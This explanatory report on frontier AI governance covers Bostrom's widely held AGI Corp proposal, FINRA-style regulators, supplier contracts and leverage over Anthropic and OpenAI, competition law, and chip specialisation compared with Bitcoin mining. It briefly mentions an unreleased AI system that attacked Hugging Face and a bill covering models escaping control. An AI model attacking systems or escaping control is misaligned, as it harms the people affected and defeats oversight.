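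In the fullest version, one listed American company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, leads the work. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and charities ideally own a significant part. The American government can block unsafe products or halt development until the company meets certain standards, but it promises not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits.

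Technical measures could back up some of those promises. Several countries might each hold a digital key, and AGI Corp's data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, six would have to withhold approval to stop the data centres. Bostrom suggests this to deter the American government from seizing the company. The countries could presumably also use it in a dispute over safety.

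On inclusiveness, Bostrom notes that Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would exclude everyone else from ownership. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. If a fraction p of people own equal shares and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p, or about 0.96 for an American project whose citizens all have equal stakes. He estimates that global share ownership would be slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the company and its shareholders would spread the gains further.

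Bostrom argues that powerful people protect what they own, so politicians and wealthy investors with shares in AGI Corp would have a reason to oppose its seizure. Foreign rivals could share in its success, so they would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. He accepts that this is not enough to make China give up its own projects today, but he thinks it might help if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

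He also considers the model unusually feasible because it relies on existing company law and property rights, needs little public money, and suits the people who now run AI companies. A new international organisation might take years or decades to create. This is a strong argument if AGI is only a few years away, because a better institution might not be ready in time.

However, wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom illustrates his proposal with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 0.2% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would have two-thirds of the votes. He says that ideally both votes and profits would be widely spread, but the founders of a sought-after company have little reason to agree to that.

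Unequal wealth is a problem for safety as well as fairness. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than dividends, because AGI could transform the world they live in. In the earlier example, early release brings the company $100 million but costs society an expected $500 million. If everyone in the world owned the same number of shares and faced the same danger, the shareholders would expect to lose more than they gained, so they would vote to wait.

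But the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. If they owned half of the company and bore only 1% of the harm, they would gain $50 million from early release and expect to lose $5 million, so they would vote for it. They would vote to wait if the harm instead fell in proportion to wealth, as it might in a global economic collapse. Many shareholders wouldn't vote themselves, though. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

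Another objection is that the model would hand vast fortunes to founders and early investors, whom some critics blame for starting a dangerous race. Its defenders can reply that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax very large gains more heavily without confiscating them. This would address some of the unfairness but do less to reduce the incentive, because even a heavily taxed fortune could tempt someone to start another frontier developer.

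The elites who protect AGI Corp from seizure would also have reason to protect it from expensive safety rules. A senator with a large holding might oppose nationalisation and a six-month halt for the same reason. Bostrom hopes that the company and the government could restrain each other, but this works less well if the people who run the government own the company's shares.

Competition may be the most serious difficulty. Bostrom accepts that if several companies are racing, one that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to another. A single company would have more freedom to pause, but to create one, the government would have to suppress or merge the company's rivals. This would concentrate power and make mistakes by that company's managers matter far more. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

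Anthropic's listing in November 2026 moved the industry closer to Bostrom's model, since people around the world could buy shares in the company. But those shareholders can't outvote the founders. No government has announced the full set of guarantees against expropriation that he recommends.

### An outside regulator instead of new owners

Lawmakers could instead leave ownership as it is and give an outside body power over dangerous decisions. In 2026 several people proposed modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join and fund. FINRA writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

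A compulsory regulator has an advantage over ownership reform because it can make every American developer run the same tests. A trust or foundation restrains only the company it controls, which may then lose customers to a less careful rival.

In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a body that would check frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

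*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest design for a FINRA-style regulator. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. The regulator would test models before developers deployed them, even if only for internal use, so it would cover unreleased systems like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Its staff would also audit training and monitoring. A government agency would approve the regulator's rules, and could write its own if the regulator failed to respond to a request.

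Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But under the proposal, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the other independents. Thomas thinks this would produce governors whom developers respect. It would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be too strict.

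The regulated companies would pay for the regulator, which creates a conflict of interest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid agencies to rate them and could try another agency if they disliked the rating. A single compulsory regulator is less vulnerable because developers can't switch to another, but they could still press for a smaller budget or friendlier governors.

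To reduce this pressure, Thomas proposes charging the suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. No developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution. But the charge would have limits based on a percentage of computing spending, so the regulator could lose income if it slowed the industry down.

Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would carry out the tests. Developers would also have to commit funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that they could not withdraw either after an unwelcome result. This is probably better protection than a few extra independent governors, but someone still has to find neutral funding for the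 standards.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. According to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent himself has warned Congress about large laboratories capturing their regulators, though his main worry was that this would stifle innovation.

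The government had not created such a regulator by early December 2026. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that in May Trump dropped a planned order for longer government reviews of models, at the urging of his adviser David Sacks. Officials later circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled.

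OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create their own AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It is unclear whether the body has started work. Without legal backing, it could not force developers to join, and it would have no supervisor like the one meant to stop FINRA from serving its members.

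Congress was considering several bills that would require independent audits or tests before release, but none had become law as of November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Some states have gone further. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Anthropic also gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce to review each large developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. A suspected 1% chance of a much larger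 disaster might not meet this test. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that developers might pay the evaluators themselves. If developers could also choose their evaluators, the system would resemble credit rating more closely than FINRA does.

The White House relies on a voluntary accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, rather than on a regulator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each company hires its own auditor, so a company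 that dislikes the findings may be able to look for a different auditor.

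## Can suppliers and investors control a developer without holding its votes?

Even when a trust or a regulator has the final say over a model, the companies that pay for the chips can make caution expensive without casting a vote. They may not need to make any demands, because a contract signed years earlier can add billions of dollars to the cost of a pause. Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 is still the clearest case of a supplier helping to reverse a board's decision, but there is no public evidence that a supplier has overruled a frontier developer on a question of safety.

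### Influence without votes

An investor can promise a large sum but pay it in stages as the developer meets targets. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, which depend on Anthropic reaching targets for computing capacity. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic can meet Amazon's targets by adding computing power, whatever it does with its models, but delaying a release could cost it some of Google's funding as well as the lost income. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a three-month delay would affect its funding.

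Fixed contracts for computing power also raise the cost of waiting. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum of $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it has to pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach. Suppose a developer postpones a model for six months, so it loses $6 billion in sales but needs $5 billion less computing. The delay costs it $1 billion if it pays only for the computing it uses, but $6 billion if it has already committed to buying that computing.

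This overstates the problem for a developer with other uses for its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026, and quotes Anthropic as saying that demand exceeds its available computing capacity. If Anthropic halted a training run, it could use the idle chips to serve more customers, at least for a while. Withdrawing a popular model would do much more financial damage.

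An exclusive contract stops a developer from buying from other suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, then had the right to match other suppliers' offers, and gave up that right in October 2025. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic also buys computing from SpaceX, a rival AI developer, for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029 but that either side can cancel. SpaceX could therefore withdraw capacity that Anthropic relies on, though Anthropic could also cancel and stop paying if it wanted to slow down.

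A partner's rights to a developer's technology matter if the developer wants to stop running a model but the partner does not. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If OpenAI's safety committee halted a model that Microsoft already had, Microsoft would have the computing power and engineers to keep running it. It is unclear whether the committee's decision would bind Microsoft.

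Investors can also refuse to fund the next round, but Anthropic's cash reserves weaken that threat for now. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* suggests that Anthropic may have listed in 2026 because it needed money, though thezvi points out that the company had spent very little of what it had raised. Anthropic may well need investors later to pay for the computing it has ordered.

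### Where a dollar goes

Suppose a cloud company buys a dollar's worth of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the dollar on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company gets its dollar back and reports it as revenue. If providing the computing costs 60 cents, the cloud company has in effect bought a dollar's worth of shares for 60 cents. The developer gets the computing but gives up part of its future profits. Computing credits have the same effect without the cash payments, because the cloud company provides computing directly in return for shares.

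The buyer does receive real computing, but the arrangement can make demand look stronger than it is, because the seller supplied the buyer's money. If investors take the extra revenue as a sign that customers want the product, they may value both companies too highly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* notes that critics have accused Anthropic of such "circular deals".

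Suppliers' investments cover only a small part of Anthropic's bills, though. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, roughly a sixth of the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Most of the rest will have to come from customers or other investors, so the contracts create pressure to sell more.

Anthropic's agreement with the chip company Broadcom involves no cash at the start. Rijo explains that an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can cover the quarterly fees with notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the agreement, and each quarter's interest adds to the debt. A dollar of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 after five years at the lower rate and $1.90 at the higher one. As a creditor, Broadcom has a right to be repaid, which shareholders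 do not. Debt of this kind lets a developer expand now but means it will need a larger income later.

### Who owns and supplies whom

The largest partnerships now look like this.

| Partner and developer | Invested | Stake | Purchases the developer has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
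| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion committed by 2023 | About 27% in October 2025 | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |

The figures for Anthropic come from its final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted all the notes it holds, but it chose not to waive a cap on conversion. Microsoft's stake was 27% at OpenAI's restructuring and is probably lower now, because OpenAI has since issued more shares.

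Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares alongside the public offering, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offer price, that purchase alone is about 0.9% of the company. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but the two companies settled on $30 billion in February 2026.

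These filings are incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and counted 18 financial or supply relationships. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four. Nvidia's filings for the year did not mention Anthropic. Less is known about OpenAI, whose listing documents are still confidential.

Anthropic's partners cannot vote their Class N stock. According to Anthropic, the stock generally converts into voting stock when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a sale would not transfer control, because the founders' 50.1% would still outvote the new owners.

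Lichtenberg estimates that Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google have made a paper gain of about $260 billion on their stakes in the company. Anthropic stock accounts for most of the $62.9 billion that Amazon gained on its private holdings between January and September 2026, so a safety decision that lowered Anthropic's value could lower Amazon's reported profit.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to their own cloud customers, keeping a fee and passing the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies might favour their own models or put their own needs first when computing capacity is scarce. Any of them that dropped Claude would lose fees and annoy customers, which limits how much pressure it could put on Anthropic by threatening to do so.

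The contracts did not prevent Anthropic from pausing its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, when most of them were already in force. But much of the computing capacity has not arrived yet, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is in place. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. A long pause could therefore be much harder to afford in 2028 than in 2026.

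### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. ITPro's *FTC announces probe into big name AI investments* reports that the FTC asked the companies how the investments affected product releases and boardroom discussions.

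The FTC staff published their report in January 2025. By then the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, while each continued to develop its own AI models. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained equity, shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted or to restrict what the developers did. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' services. The staff also found that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that might be unavailable to others. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, warned that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they needed to build AI.

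The study was about competition, not catastrophes, and contained no allegation that any company had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, dissented from part of the report.

Some ties have since loosened. OpenAI can buy computing from Microsoft's rivals, and Anthropic has added Microsoft as a supplier. But the investments have grown far larger, and Nvidia and Microsoft now have financial interests in both developers. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC is now also looking at safety, and that in October 2026 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives as part of a wider investigation.

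### Splitting chips, cloud and models

Competition lawyers use "structural separation" more narrowly, to mean a rule that stops a company from running essential infrastructure while competing with the businesses that depend on it. "Layer separation" is a clearer name for this. It would not necessarily take control of a developer away from people who profit from it, because a developer independent of its suppliers could still have ordinary shareholders.

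Khan, who later chaired the FTC, made the general case in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). A dominant platform, such as a large online marketplace, can see its rivals' sales and give its own products better treatment. A regulator could order it to be fair, but would have to check many decisions about prices and rankings. A ban on owning competing businesses is easier to enforce and gives the platform much less reason to cheat.

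Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply similar ideas to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Lawmakers could forbid a company that is dominant in one layer from operating in another. Google, which is active in all four, might have to separate its cloud and chip businesses from the team that builds its Gemini models. Amazon might have to stop developing models and sell its stake in Anthropic, while Nvidia might have to sell its shares in developers.

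Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal-access rules, which would require a cloud company to serve all customers on similar terms without favouring an affiliate. If Google had 100,000 new chips, and its own researchers and Anthropic each wanted 80,000, Google could not give its researchers all 80,000 and leave Anthropic with 20,000. Equal-access rules would be useful even without separation, though someone would have to check how Google allocated the chips.

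The ownership rules would need careful drafting. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods that they produced or owned. Three years later the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. An AI rule that counted only voting shares would similarly exclude Amazon's whole stake in Anthropic. The rule would also have to cover non-voting shares and convertible notes, and probably loans like Broadcom's. Even if Amazon were then forced to sell its shares, Anthropic's $110 billion contract would remain in place.

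### Would a split make catastrophe less likely?

In the earlier example, a developer could earn $100 million by releasing a model early, but the release would cause an expected $500 million of harm to society. Suppose that waiting would also make the developer miss a revenue target and lose $300 million of supplier funding. Waiting then costs it $400 million. The board counts both the company's money and the harm to society. Each rival has a 30% chance of releasing a model with the same danger, and the harm can happen only once.

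| Rivals | Chance that at least one releases | Expected harm averted by waiting | Choice with the supplier's condition | Choice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $350 million | Release | Wait |
| 2 | 51% | $245 million | Release | Wait |
| 4 | 76% | $120 million | Release | Wait |
| 5 | 83% | $84 million | Release | Release |

Removing the supplier's condition changes the board's decision if there are no more than four rivals. If layer separation also increased the number of rivals from one to five, the board would release the model anyway. Layer separation therefore helps here only if it weakens suppliers' leverage without attracting too many new developers.

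Adding developers increases the risk further if each model could go wrong separately. If two developers each release a model with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 2%, and with six developers it is almost 6%. In the race model, having more teams can also make everyone less careful.

It is hard to predict whether a split would create more developers. Equal access to chips would help newcomers, but banning suppliers from investing would remove one of newcomers' main sources of money. Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market instead, but a small laboratory may have no other source of funding. A Gemini business separated from Google would lose funding from Google's advertising profits and have to find outside investors, so the split could make it more dependent on them.

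A split could also leave less money behind each developer to pay for an accident. In the example, a developer with $1 billion in assets ignores most of a possible $50 billion loss. A division of a company with more than $50 billion would have reason to count the whole loss, and would wait. Separating the division would bring back the incentive to take the risk. A rich parent helps less if it keeps the developer in a subsidiary, because courts usually don't make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, though the scandal could still hurt the parent badly.

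Equal-access rules create a different danger, because they require cloud companies to serve even reckless developers. American railways similarly have to carry chlorine in general, even though a leak could kill many people and ruin the railway. Lawmakers could avoid this by guaranteeing equal access only to developers that pass safety tests. A cloud company could then refuse a developer that failed, but would still have to serve a commercial rival that passed.

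Competition law may also hinder agreements to slow AI development. Two developers with disinterested boards might both want to wait, but a court could treat an agreement between them as illegal collusion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law so they can agree on limits. His suspicion is reasonable, since such agreements could also keep prices high and newcomers out. But a government that created more developers and prevented them from coordinating would need to impose the limits itself.

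A narrower reform would change the contracts and leave ownership alone. Lawmakers could ban funding that depends on sales targets, or let a developer suspend its minimum payments while it halts a model for safety reasons. This would reduce suppliers' leverage without trying to add competitors. Suppliers would probably charge more for such contracts, and a small developer might struggle to find a supplier willing to accept the risk. A developer might also invent a safety problem to escape a bad deal, so an independent body would have to confirm that the danger was real.

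## How do specialised chips change who holds power in an industry?

Chip suppliers have leverage over AI developers because a developer cannot easily buy elsewhere. A developer can escape some of this leverage by designing its own chips, but only a company that would use them on a vast scale can afford to. Specialised chips therefore tend to favour firms that are already large. In Bitcoin mining, they pushed out people with ordinary computers within a few years, and one manufacturer now dominates the market for mining hardware. The same economics apply to AI, but less strongly because models keep changing.

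### From general processors to hard-wired chips

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a laptop, carries out instructions a few at a time. It can run any program, but it spends much of its energy reading instructions and moving data instead of doing arithmetic. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw video game graphics, but it also suits AI because AI computation consists mostly of multiplications that can run at the same time. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits for one kind of computation, so it can leave out whatever that computation doesn't need.

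In AI, much of the saving comes from fetching less data from memory. A language model contains billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during training. An ordinary chip fetches weights from memory again for each token (a word or part of one) that the model produces. AI Central's *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, estimates that modern AI chips use roughly 90% of their energy to move data. A busy GPU can use each fetch to serve many users, but a chip with the weights built into its circuits doesn't need to fetch them.

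| Chip | What its makers fix | What its owner can still change |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Basic instructions | The whole program |
| GPU | Many parallel arithmetic units | Any program that suits them |
| General AI ASIC | Circuits for AI arithmetic | The model |
| Hard-wired chip, architecture only | The model's structure | The weights |
| Hard-wired chip, weights included | The model itself | Small add-on adjustments |

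Hard-wired chips are for inference, which means running a finished model. Training changes the weights constantly, so a chip with fixed weights can't do it.

### When a specialised chip pays for itself

A company has to pay for a chip's design before it can make the first one. It needs engineers, software and photomasks, the stencils that print circuits onto silicon. Let F be this design cost, g the cost of a unit of work on a general chip, and a the cost on the specialised one. The specialised chip breaks even after

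N = F / (g − a)

units of work. As an invented example, suppose the design costs $100 million, and a million tokens cost $1.00 on general chips and $0.10 on the specialised one. The company saves $0.90 per million tokens, so it has to produce about 111 trillion tokens to recover the design cost. If it serves a trillion tokens a day, that takes less than four months. If it serves 50 billion a day, it takes about six years, and the design will almost certainly be obsolete by then.

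Makers of general chips will also keep improving their products. If they cut their cost to $0.30, the saving from a specialised chip falls to $0.20 and the break-even volume rises to 500 trillion tokens. A specialised chip that works as planned can therefore still lose money if it doesn't reach that volume.

High volume also makes each chip cheaper. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that masks for an older manufacturing process cost $2 million to $3 million, which adds about $250 to each chip in a run of 10,000 but $2.50 in a run of a million. A device with a 7-billion-weight model built in would cost $415 in the small run and $167 in the large one. A small company therefore could not match a large one's price, even with equally good engineers.

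Newer processes and larger models cost far more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, simulated a design for GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with about 120 billion weights. Each chip would hold a different part of the model, so the obvious approach would need a separate set of masks for each chip, costing at least $6 billion in total. Their design puts the weights into the upper layers of wiring, so the chips can share most of their masks. They estimate a design cost of $184 million, plus $44.3 million each time the developer changes the weights. At the hypothetical saving of $0.90 per million tokens, the first version would break even after about 204 trillion tokens and each update after another 49 trillion.

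Liu and colleagues calculate that the system would cost about $275 million over three years with yearly updates, compared with $530 million for a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Nobody has built it, and the comparison probably overstates the savings because it is based on an H100 producing only 45 tokens a second, far fewer than a GPU can produce when it serves many users at once.

### How ASICs changed Bitcoin

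Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record. Their computers run guesses through a fixed mathematical function. The first miner to get a result below a target wins newly created bitcoin. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks so that someone wins roughly every ten minutes, however many machines take part. A miner's expected income therefore depends on its share of the total computing power.

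When Bitcoin began in 2009, people mined it on home computers. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), miners had started using GPUs by October 2010. In 2011 they moved to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Manufacturers announced the first mining ASICs in 2012 and delivered them in 2013.

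The Bitcoin network's computing power grew more than 400-fold in 2013. A miner who had 1% of it at the start of the year and bought no new machines would have had about 0.002% at the end, while paying the same electricity bill. *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis* (2016) concludes that the new hardware made GPU mining irrelevant.

Production of Bitcoin mining chips quickly became concentrated. In 2014, about a dozen companies made all the specialised mining devices, according to *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014). *The Looming Threat of China* (2018) reports that one of them, China's Bitmain, claimed to have made 70% of the mining chips used worldwide in 2017. In Cambridge's survey of mining firms, Bitmain had 82.0% of the market in June 2024, MicroBT 15.0% and Canaan 2.1%. The survey covered about half of the network's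 computing power and probably over-represented American miners, but these limitations can't explain such a large lead for Bitmain.

A dominant manufacturer can decide who gets the best machines and when. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* lists tricks manufacturers might be tempted to use, such as delaying delivery for a year or hiding how many machines they have sold so that buyers overestimate their profits. A manufacturer could even mine with its customers' machines and electricity. The paper warns about these incentives but does not find that particular companies acted on them.

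Mining is less concentrated than chip making. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. At the end of 2024, the four largest pools had 78% of the network's computing power. But pools don't own most of the machines, and a miner that distrusts its pool can switch to another almost at once. Mining firms' share of rewards is a better measure of ownership. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Update* (2025) reports that the top four firms received nearly 20% of monthly rewards in mid-2025, more than double their share in early 2022.

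Economists disagree about whether better chips must concentrate mining. In the simplest models, efficient miners expand until few others can mine profitably. If ten equally efficient miners compete without limits on their size, an eleventh whose costs are 12% higher will lose money. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021) adds a limit on how much cheap electricity each miner can get. With that limit, the most efficient miners can't take over the market, and better hardware helps higher-cost miners catch up. The paper treats chip making as a separate industry, though, so its result isn't evidence against Bitmain's dominance.

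Governments also had some power over Bitcoin mining because they could force out miners whose machines were in their territory. Pools managed from China grew from 42% of the network's computing power in January 2015 to 77% in January 2018, though their members could be anywhere. When China cracked down on mining in 2021, the network's computing power dropped sharply, but it ended the year 18% higher than it began because miners had moved their machines or opened sites abroad.

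### Currencies that tried to keep ASICs out

Some other cryptocurrencies used computations meant to suit ordinary computers. Litecoin, launched in 2011, used a function that needs more memory than Bitcoin's, because memory is expensive to put on a specialised chip. Litecoin's value rose enough to justify the cost of designing ASICs for it, and they were on sale by 2014. Ethereum's function relied even more heavily on memory and resisted specialised hardware for longer, but Bitmain announced a machine for it in 2018. Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022.

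Monero kept changing its function instead. When Bitmain announced a Monero ASIC in 2018, Monero's developers changed the function and made the machine useless. The network's computing power then fell steeply, which suggested that someone had already been secretly mining with ASICs. In the formula, each change reset the number of units produced to zero and made F much harder to recover. In 2019, Monero adopted a function that runs randomly generated programs, so an efficient chip for it has to resemble a CPU.

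Monero's resistance to ASICs has worked fairly well, but it mostly moved concentrated power from chip makers to the programmers who write the software, because their decisions could destroy a manufacturer's investment overnight.

### What carries over to AI

Scale is an advantage in AI, as it is in cryptocurrency mining. A developer with a billion users can spread a chip design cost that would bankrupt a small laboratory. Control of scarce manufacturing also matters in both industries. Cambridge Judge Business School lists access to chip factories, capital and expertise as barriers for new makers of mining machines, and AI chip designers wait for capacity at the same few factories.

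Bitcoin's mining function has stayed the same since 2009, so a mining chip becomes obsolete only when someone makes a better one. AI developers, however, release new models every few months, and each one can make a chip hard-wired for an earlier model worthless. This puts them in roughly the position of Monero's programmers, who changed its mining algorithm to keep specialised chip makers out, although AI developers release new models to improve their product.

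Miners also divide a fixed reward, so one miner's gain is another's loss. Cheaper AI, by contrast, can attract new customers and uses, which leaves room for several chip designs. Most AI chips can also run many models, whereas a mining ASIC has almost no use besides mining. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that the mining company HIVE was ordering more Bitmain machines for Bitcoin while supplying GPU computing to Bell Canada. Miners who move into AI can reuse their buildings and power connections, but they have to buy new chips.

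Because a mining ASIC has no other use, its owner has a financial reason to protect the network it mines. Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that an attacker would need about $11 billion of machines to take over the Bitcoin network, and a successful attack could make those machines nearly worthless. An AI developer with chips hard-wired to run one model would have a similar reason to keep using that model, even if it turned out to be dangerous.

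### In-house chips and the companies that buy their rivals

Google has used its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since 2015. They are ASICs designed for neural-network arithmetic, but they can run any suitable model. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also designed AI chips. Nvidia's prices include profit, so a developer can save money by using its own chip even if that chip is no better than Nvidia's. A company may also get a better price from Nvidia once it has a credible alternative.

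Google now supplies its chips to other companies as well as using them to reduce its own purchases. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* reports that Google leases TPUs to Meta, offers them to cloud customers and has an internal goal of capturing 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. This weakens Nvidia's hold over developers but gives Google more influence over companies that compete with its own Gemini models, including Anthropic.

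A company that designs its own chips still depends on the factories that make them. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* mentions a report that Google has booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. A small developer could not place an order that large and would probably have to wait behind companies that can.

Large chip makers have been buying technology from start-ups whose new designs could threaten them. In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, struck a $20 billion deal with Groq, whose chips keep a model's weights in fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Tom's Hardware describes the deal as a licence, while Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* calls it a purchase of assets. Either way, it gave Nvidia the technology of a possible rival, and AI Central reports that much of Groq's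 design team also moved to Nvidia.

AMD (2026), Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced in August that it would buy Taalas, a Toronto start-up that builds whole AI models into the circuitry of its chips. It completed the purchase on 17 November, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026). AMD has not disclosed the price, but *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) puts it at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models.

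### Llama and Gemini in silicon

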